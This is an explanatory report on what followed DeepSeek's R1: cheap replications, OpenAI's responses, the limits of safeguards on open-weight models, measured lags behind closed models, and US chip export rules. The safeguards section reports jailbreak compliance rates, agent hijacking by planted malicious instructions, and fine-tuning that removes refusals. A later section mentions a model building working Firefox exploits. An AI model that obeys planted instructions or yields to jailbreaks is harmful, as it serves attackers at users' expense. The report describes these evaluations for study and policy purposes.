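**TinyZero** used DeepSeek's published method but not its weights. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, announced it on 24 January, four days after R1 came out. Pan's group started from Alibaba's Qwen base models, which had not learned to reason at length, and trained them on Countdown, a game of combining a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The group rewarded correct answers, as DeepSeek had, and a program could check them instantly.

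The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned only to guess. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to propose a combination, check the total, and try another if it was wrong. Pan said the experiment cost under $30. DeepSeek had failed to improve a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME, but Countdown is so much easier that a small model sometimes finds the answer by chance, and training can then reinforce what worked. Pan's group also found that PPO, the older algorithm, worked about as well as GRPO.

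Within a week, and for less than the price of a textbook, TinyZero reproduced the mechanism behind R1-Zero on a toy problem. The resulting model was not useful for practical work, but the project independently confirmed that rewarding a model for correct answers can lead it to check and revise its work without any examples to copy.

**Open-R1**, the project Hugging Face had announced to rebuild the missing parts of DeepSeek's release, began by collecting solutions from R1. Its engineers ran R1 on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, producing about 180,000 solutions a day, until they had two solutions to each of 400,000 mathematics problems. They kept about 220,000 problems for which R1 had produced a correct solution, and published the collection on 10 February. At that rate, the 800,000 solutions would have taken four and a half days, or about 55,000 GPU hours, which would cost roughly $110,000 at the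 $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on this collection came within about a point of DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size on MATH-500 but trailed it by more on the 2024 AIME. In May 2025, Hugging Face said it had completed this first step, copying DeepSeek's distilled models. It had not yet finished the harder steps of rebuilding R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at scale and then the whole sequence that led to R1. Outsiders could copy R1's ability into small models within weeks, but remaking R1 itself from public materials required far more computing and data than they had.

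**s1**, published on 31 January by a team led from Stanford University, started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions. It was trained on 1,000 difficult and varied questions, selected from about 59,000, with worked solutions from a Gemini model whose chain of thought Google was then showing to users. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about 7 GPU hours, or $14 at $2 an hour.

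The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, s1 scored 59.6% against o1-preview's 73.3%, so the cheap training closed the gap in competition mathematics, but much of it remained in science.

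| Project | Starting model | What it learned from | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen base models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Rewards for correct answers | Under $30 | Learned to check and revise in one number game |
| Open-R1 (first step) | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | R1's worked solutions | About 55,000 GPU hours to produce the solutions | Close to DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size |
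| s1 | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 worked solutions from Gemini | About 7 GPU hours for training | 56.7% on the 2024 AIME |

These costs, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, leave out a great deal. All three projects began with a model that Alibaba had paid to train and then given away, and two of them also relied on a reasoning model that someone else had built. The small cost reported for s1 also excludes the experiments before the final run.

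s1 is the most awkward of the three for a company trying to protect a lead, because it owed nothing to DeepSeek's weights. OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought, but once Google was displaying a comparable model's reasoning, the Stanford team could get what it needed there. A capability that two or three companies have is only as well protected as the least careful of them makes it. When the s1 team later replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's for the same 1,000 questions, the model improved again.

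DeepSeek's method spread further through academic research. Huan Sun, the Ohio State researcher who had tested R1, told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, since updated) sorts the resulting variations on the method by which questions the developer trains on, how it collects the model's attempts, and how strongly each attempt changes the model. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who peer-reviewed the R1 paper, said that researchers were also trying to extend the approach beyond mathematics and coding.

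### How the sellers of closed models responded

OpenAI changed several things in the months after R1. Its own statements support crediting DeepSeek with some of these changes but not others.

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January and included it in ChatGPT's free plan. It was the first reasoning model free users had received, although OpenAI had earlier planned to give them o1-mini. DeepSeek had little to do with the release date, since Sam Altman had promised o3-mini for around the end of January when he announced it on 20 December 2024. It is less clear whether DeepSeek influenced the decision to offer the model for free. Altman announced free access on 23 January, three days after R1 came out, without giving a reason. On 27 January he praised what R1 could do for its price, called the competition invigorating, and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

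Developers paid $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, which OpenAI said matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at its medium setting. OpenAI's price for that level of reasoning had therefore fallen from $60 to $4.40 per million output tokens in 45 days, though R1 still cost half as much. Competition probably affected the price, but OpenAI did not say so, and it had been working on a small, cheap reasoning model before R1 existed. In June, OpenAI cut the price of the full o3 by 80%, to $2 for input and $8 for output, and credited more efficient software for running the model. By then, Google was also a strong competitor.

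In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, Altman said that OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version of its models' thinking, with "credit to R1 for updating us". Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, said in the same session that OpenAI would not show all of it because competitors would distil it. On 6 February OpenAI began giving o3-mini's users fuller summaries of the model's reasoning but kept the raw chain of thought hidden.

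The trend towards openness about reasoning did not last. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed the model's raw reasoning, citing trust and research interest and not mentioning DeepSeek. In May, Google replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries, and Anthropic did much the same for long chains of thought with Claude 4. R1 had persuaded companies that users liked to see a model's reasoning, but showing it was as commercially risky as before.

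OpenAI's largest concession came on 5 August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The licence lets anyone use, alter and sell them. OpenAI said the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, a reasoning model it was then selling, on core reasoning tests.

R1 clearly played some part in OpenAI's decision to release an open-weight model. Altman had said in the Reddit session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's top priority. He announced the plan for an open-weight model at the end of March. After the release, he told CNBC that without it the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a major reason for the decision, though not the only one. He was referring to Chinese models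 in general, and by August Alibaba's Qwen was at least as important among them as DeepSeek. OpenAI also kept the weights of every model it was selling private, so the model it released was somewhat less capable than its best.

### What happens to the safeguards

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, ban customers, and withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It began restoring the earlier version within days, and customers could not choose to keep the update.

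DeepSeek had those powers only over its own website and API. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that users may jailbreak the model to get dangerous instructions, that better reasoning could make those instructions more practical to carry out, and that fine-tuning a public model could compromise its built-in protections. It rates the safety of R1 by itself as "moderate", comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It claims a "superior standard" only when the model runs with DeepSeek's filtering system, which does not come with the downloaded model.

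Retraining a model also has legitimate uses. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 trained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, such as those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity had gathered about 40,000 questions on some 300 censored subjects, and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. DeepSeek could not prevent this, just as it could not prevent a criminal from removing the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* notes that fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training when a developer with harmless aims trains it on harmless data.

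The US government published its own tests on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute NIST, compared R1, the May 2025 update called R1-0528, and DeepSeek's newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported these main results:

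| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber security |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them |
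| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and the US models with 8% |
| Political bias | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |

CAISI works for a government that wanted American AI to win, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by declaring that American AI "dominates". But CAISI cautioned that its measurements had known methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk. The cost result depends on comparing DeepSeek's best model with one American model chosen afterwards from four. It also uses prices from September, when American companies had had eight months to respond to R1.

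The jailbreaking result is more convincing because it roughly agrees with DeepSeek's own. Using different questions and methods, DeepSeek had reported 85.9% for the original R1 and 4.3% with its filter on. The filtered figure is lower than the 8% that CAISI measured for American models. CAISI says it ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights and did not test the company's hosted service. Its 94% therefore measures what a person with a private copy can get, which is the relevant figure for misuse. It is weaker evidence of whether DeepSeek's engineers were worse than OpenAI's at making a hosted service safe.

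Better safety training would make a downloaded model harder to misuse by prompting alone, but it would not rule out misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, states that people who host such models themselves can bypass the safeguards, however robust they are.

That leaves a developer with the choice of what to release, and OpenAI took precautions before releasing gpt-oss. Altman postponed it in July 2025 for more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI removed some dangerous material from the training data. To see what a capable attacker might achieve, it also trained a copy of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cyber security, and concluded that the copy stayed below the level its safety policy classes as high risk. That result depends on how well OpenAI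 imitated an attacker, and better retraining methods may appear while the weights are still in circulation.

Microsoft added R1-0528, DeepSeek's update to R1, to its catalogue on 6 June, nine days after DeepSeek released it (Moneypenny, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*). CAISI found the update to be the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, but DeepSeek could not make users of the January version switch.

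## How long leads over open-weight models have lasted, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for 130 days when DeepSeek published R1. Researchers have since measured the leads of many other models over open-weight ones, and their estimates range from about two to ten months. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they measured.

### What the 130 days measure

Lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a score to when an open-weight model first matches it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 130 days before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The lag is 46 days if counted from the full o1's release to ChatGPT subscribers, and 34 days if counted from its release to developers.

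The right start date depends on the test. R1 scored far above o1-preview on the AIME, slightly below it on GPQA Diamond, and below even GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

| Test | R1's score | Closed model already at about that level or above | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | o1, December 2024 (79.2%) | 34 to 46 days |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | o1-preview, September 2024 (73.3%) | 130 days |
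| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | GPT-4o, May 2024 (38.2%) | At least 252 days |

An overall index combines gaps like these into one number, so R1's lag on an index depends partly on how much of that index is mathematics.

Researchers can also measure the lag in two directions. Looking back, they find the closed model that today's best open-weight model matches and ask how old it is. Looking forward, they ask when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. A government deciding whether to pay for access would want the forward-looking answer, but nobody can measure that until the match happens. Nearly all published estimates look back. If a closed model makes an unusually large jump, the backward-looking lag does not show it at first, then grows by one day every day until an open-weight model reaches the new level.

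### Five releases on one index

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026), who writes books and a blog about language models, measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as each major open-weight model to the day that model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years, unlike its better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions.

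| Model | Developer | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

R1 trailed by 130 days on this index because a model on sale on 12 September 2024 scored at least as high, although R1 beat o1-preview by 35 points on the AIME.

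These figures measure the lag on the day an open-weight model was released, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is not yet known how long that lead will last.

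Extending a trend line doesn't help much in predicting the lag. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day. Dborin had not trusted the line. The same calculation over 18 benchmarks gave an almost flat average of just under five months, and much of the overall improvement came from coding.

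### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores since January 2023 and measured how long the open-weight scores lagged behind the closed ones. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounded the average down to three months.

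In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year. It calculated the lag for each day and got an average of four months. The two results are too close, and the first too uncertain, to show that the gap was growing.

Both averages depend on a generous rule about ties. A model's ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly worse. For example, GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in April 2026, scored 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. But the margin of error on GLM-5.1's score ran from 147.6 to 157.1, so it could also count as level with stronger models released after GPT-5. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

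A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap in score was 8 points, and according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the Firefox browser, got 4.4 months from a different kind of data. The evaluator METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that the leading closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open-weight ones, and that the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is then the time closed models need to grow by that ratio:

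5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also estimated that the task length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both rates held, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. Dborin's experience with trend lines is a reason to doubt that projection.

### Cyber security

Governments care especially about how long open-weight models lag behind in cyber security, because defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses before attackers can run a comparable model with no safeguards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

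The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself from start to finish. One of them takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than tasks, and a model that knows enough about hacking may still stall because it plans badly over long periods.

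AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so although R1 was close to o1 in mathematics, open-weight models at the time were not as close in everything.

The US government's CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month with its own benchmarks and also found that the model's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which was 131 days older. Because the two agencies used different tests, this 131-day lag is one of the better-supported figures. On overall ability, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was 187 days older.

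Neither result shows how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) later reported that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

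By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for cyber security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated for Epoch AI that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That was roughly March or April 2026, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with the April jump or only with the models just before it.

An old capability can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users.

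### Public tests and private tests

Independent researchers compared closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 and found a larger gap than Epoch AI had. They set a threshold at every 5% on most of the benchmarks and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so, which gave them about 110 intervals. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks whose questions are public and roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

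This method produces longer lags than Raschka's. Suppose closed models pass 50% on a test in January and 60% in June, and no open-weight model passes either mark until one passes both in September. The lag is three months by Raschka's method. The threshold method gives three months for the 60% mark and eight for the 50% mark, an average of five and a half.

That doesn't explain why private tests show a wider gap than public ones, since the researchers counted both the same way. The most likely cause is that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions, deliberately or not, or tune their models towards public tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation.

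| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was only two months older than GLM-5.2, so the lag would have been very short. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own benchmark, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than even Opus 4.6.

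The case for contamination is a little weaker than it looks from the table. The best models all score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so their scores barely distinguish them, and a harder public test might show a gap too.

Other errors make the gap on private tests look too large. People who run these tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese company, so they often use an outside host that promises not to store the questions. Some hosts run the model with faults in their setup, which lower its scores and are hard to detect. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Closed models can also have an unfair advantage on a private test. OpenAI, for example, has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics questions. Benchmark owners also usually test more closed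 models than open-weight ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026), who writes the Interconnects newsletter, agreed that open-weight models were far behind on a few unusual tests. He also found them weaker in use, as they handled long texts less well and he had to restart them more often. He suspected that the leading Chinese developers focused slightly more on benchmarks than American ones did, but thought it would be naive to attribute their success to that.

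The private tests probably better show how a model does on unfamiliar work, though eight to ten months may somewhat overstate the lead because of the errors in hosting and sampling.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Every estimate of lag counts from the date a closed model becomes public, but developers sometimes have a model long before then. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing its scores. A lag counted from the release leaves out those 117 days and whatever time OpenAI spent testing the model before the announcement.

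Epoch AI and Raschka both warn about this. Epoch AI adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. This is a bigger problem for dangerous capabilities, which developers have the most reason to withhold or, as with Mythos, to offer only to some users. Outsiders can then only guess when the lead began.

### Whether R1 was an unusual low point

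A comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. If that is right, R1 is a poor guide to how long later leads last.

But their low point depends heavily on one pair of models. On its release day, R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had crossed on 12 September, and each counted as a 4.3-month gap. That is within the four to six months they found on public tests for 2026, so most of the growth in the gap since R1 is on private tests.

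R1 does not stand out on other measurements. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B, released before R1, and both Kimi models, released after it, came closer to the closed models than R1 did. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the summer of 2024. By that measure the gap had closed, and it reopened when OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities narrowed between 2025 and 2026.

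In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain these movements as a cycle. They divide the history of language models into an era of early scaling, an era of reasoning and an era of agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. In each era, one company discovers something new and takes the lead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They ran each era's main benchmarks themselves, because a benchmark from one era is a poor measure of models from another. They found that the time open-weight models took to catch the era's first closed model halved with each new era.

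The halving pattern is weak evidence for a forecast because three eras give only two halvings. Cloutier and colleagues also had to choose the models and benchmarks for each era, and they acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is too strong, since AWS reported thousands of customers for DeepSeek's models by March 2025. But R1 was barely better than V3 at software engineering, which companies were soon paying far more for than competition mathematics.

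R1 was therefore not unusually quick. It was easier to produce than some later followers because o1's main strength was in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can easily check the answers. Lambert argues that the best closed models are now moving into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training needs specialised tasks and private data. Leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new training tasks, and followers buy the same material later at a steep discount. If that continues, followers will keep up where they can buy the training tasks, and may take longer where the leader keeps them to itself.

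### The warning of a nine-month gap

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, 27 November 2026), Ahmed warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and chip software, and a crackdown on distillation.

Nine months is a plausible figure for some models and some tests, and is in the middle of the range that the 17-benchmark comparison found on private tests. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, it put GLM-5.2, a better model from another Chinese company, about six months behind. A single company's lag can be much longer than that of open-weight models as a group, and customers can download the best model available.

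Nine months overstates how far the best Chinese models trailed in November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three weeks earlier, was 64 days behind on Raschka's index, and doubling that to allow for inflated public scores gives just over four months. The longest lag in Raschka's list is for an American model, Amazon's Ergo, even though Amazon faced no export controls. The warning makes more sense as a forecast about 2027. It could come true if the chip shortage or the loss of American models' outputs starts to slow Chinese developers, but the 2026 measurements do not yet show a slowdown.

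### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Lag measures how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. It doesn't measure how many people can afford to use that level of ability, which has changed faster.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

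Other estimates also show prices falling, but at widely varying rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found falls of about five- to tenfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which one of its researchers described in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, found falls of ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* estimated that costs on a code-editing benchmark halved every one to two and a half months, depending only on how the line was fitted to the data.

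At a rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of about 2.5 in 130 days. R1's price was one twenty-seventh of o1's, a drop that would take about 15 months at that rate, so competition probably contributed to it as well as better engineering.

Open-weight models have continued to cost less than the closed models they match. On tasks in AISI's cyber tests that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. AISI ran V4 Pro through other hosts, so its actual bill may have differed.

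The hardware also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models overall.

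## US attempts to decide who gets chips and models, January 2025 and June 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek published R1, the US government issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule set out how many advanced AI chips each country could buy and where companies could send the weights of the largest closed models, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026 the government barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, a ban that lasted 18 days.

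### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule. It took effect at once (BIS, 2025), but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, 120 days after publication, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. From then on they would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions.

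Licensing decisions depended mostly on where the buyer was based. BIS would normally approve sales to 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. It would normally refuse sales to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Every other country got a fixed allowance. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that India's allowance was the same size as the Solomon Islands'.

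The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the limits for this middle group in numbers of advanced GPUs:

| Buyer in the middle group | Limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | About 1,700 a year | None, and the chips did not count towards the country's allowance |
| A whole country | 50,000 | Exporters applied for licences |
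| A country with a government agreement | 100,000 | The government aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the US |
| A company with "national verified end user" status | 320,000 over two years | The company met US security standards |

The security standards covered a company's ownership, staff, suppliers and computer systems. A company based in one of the 18 allied countries could apply for a better status that let it place up to 7% of its AI computing capacity in countries around the world.

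BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a rating of a chip's speed. Each country's allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly 15,800 TPP each. A company with national status could have had about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025 (633 million TPP) and 320,000 in 2027 (5,064 million TPP).

These allowances were large compared with the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. That is only a fifth more chips than a single organisation in India could have bought each year without a licence, and 4% of India's national allowance. The rule might have limited the largest data centres, but it would have allowed a cluster like DeepSeek's almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries.

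The doubled allowance was an access offer of the kind Clare, Manning and Dennis describe. A government that aligned its technology policy with Washington's would get another 50,000 chips.

### A threshold based on computing

The rule also contained the first US export control on AI models. A company would need a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10^26 or more operations. BIS would normally approve transfers to the 18 allies and to companies based there, and refuse the rest. American and allied companies could keep their own copies in data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without a licence. The control covered only the weights, so a customer in India could have used the same model through an API.

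Published weights were exempt because US export law does not apply to published technology. BIS also exempted some closed models, because there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download a model that is as good. It compared models by the computing used to train them, so a closed model needed no licence if it had taken fewer operations to train than the most advanced published model. If Meta had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the threshold for closed models would have risen to that number.

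A company could also train a published model further and keep the result closed without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed under 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher.

R1 did not change any of these numbers. V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold, and turning it into R1 added only about 5% to the GPU hours. The published model nearest the threshold was probably still Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken about ten times as many operations as V3 and did worse on most tests. The rule therefore treated the weights of closed models as just as sensitive as it had the week before, even though an open-weight model had matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests.

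OpenAI has never disclosed how much computing it used to train o1. If it used more than 10^26 operations, then from 15 May it would have needed a licence to give an Indian company a copy of o1's weights, and would probably not have got one, although the same company could have been running R1 since January. If it used less, the rule did not cover o1.

There are still good reasons to base the threshold on computing. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, while measuring ability means testing a finished model, and companies and regulators can argue about the tests. But a computing threshold goes out of date. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by the researchers Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, notes that better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes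 10^26 operations today would take V3's 3 × 10^24 in 40 months. BIS let the threshold rise when somebody published a bigger model, but had no mechanism for lowering it as training became more efficient.

### The withdrawal of May 2025

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as its main reasons that the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The announcement did not mention R1 or open-weight models.

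BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it. It did not send a final rule to the White House for review until February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). That June, the control on closed weights was still a requirement, but BIS was choosing not to enforce it.

ArentFox Schiff had expected the incoming administration to keep the Biden-era controls because many of its officials wanted to be tough on China. This was half right, as BIS kept the controls on China but gave up the limits on countries like India. On the day it dropped the rule, BIS also published warnings about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. BIS dropped the rule before any government had to decide whether to align its policies with Washington's in exchange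 for 50,000 extra chips.

### Did R1 show that chip controls had failed?

The US had already introduced its controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. R1 set off an argument about whether they worked.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that they might be speeding China up. American companies could buy all the chips they wanted and had little reason to use them carefully, while Chinese engineers had to find more efficient methods. Once China could make its own leading chips, it would have the chips and the better methods. The commentary added that a black market already supplied controlled chips and that Chinese companies could often use chips located in other countries. It wanted the US to rely on domestic investment instead. (Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft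 are among its donors, though it says donors do not influence its findings.)

V3 supports this argument only in part. Mixture of experts and compressed attention make a model cheaper for anybody, and DeepSeek might well have wanted them even without export controls. Much of its other work made up for the H800's slow links, and a company with H100s would have had less need for it.

Lin and Heim replied that if scarcity produced better AI, small start-ups would lead the field rather than companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. They also thought the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek's A100s predated the controls, and its H800s were legal because of a mistake in the 2022 rules, which the Commerce Department noticed within a month but took another eleven months to correct. Without that mistake, they wrote, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, whose computing performance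 is 6.7 times lower than the H100's. Chinese buyers also had time to stockpile the fast memory that AI chips need, because reports of a planned ban appeared in July 2024 and the ban came in December.

The Foundation for American Innovation agreed in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* that controls require patience. It wanted BIS to be able to check where chips are and to run a whistleblower programme.

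DeepSeek's own remarks support the case for keeping the controls. Lin and Heim quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "the embargo on high-end chips" was the company's main constraint. Its engineers also blamed regulation for the small size of their cluster. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped DeepSeek, though a company can learn something from a constraint that slows it down overall.

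Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that R1 made chip controls more important. Amodei reasoned that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same or more and get a smarter model. Because DeepSeek had published its methods, everyone would soon have them, and the companies with the most chips would gain the most. Lin and Heim made a similar point about using models, since reasoning models do better with more computing per answer. A country that downloads R1 still needs chips to run it for millions of people.

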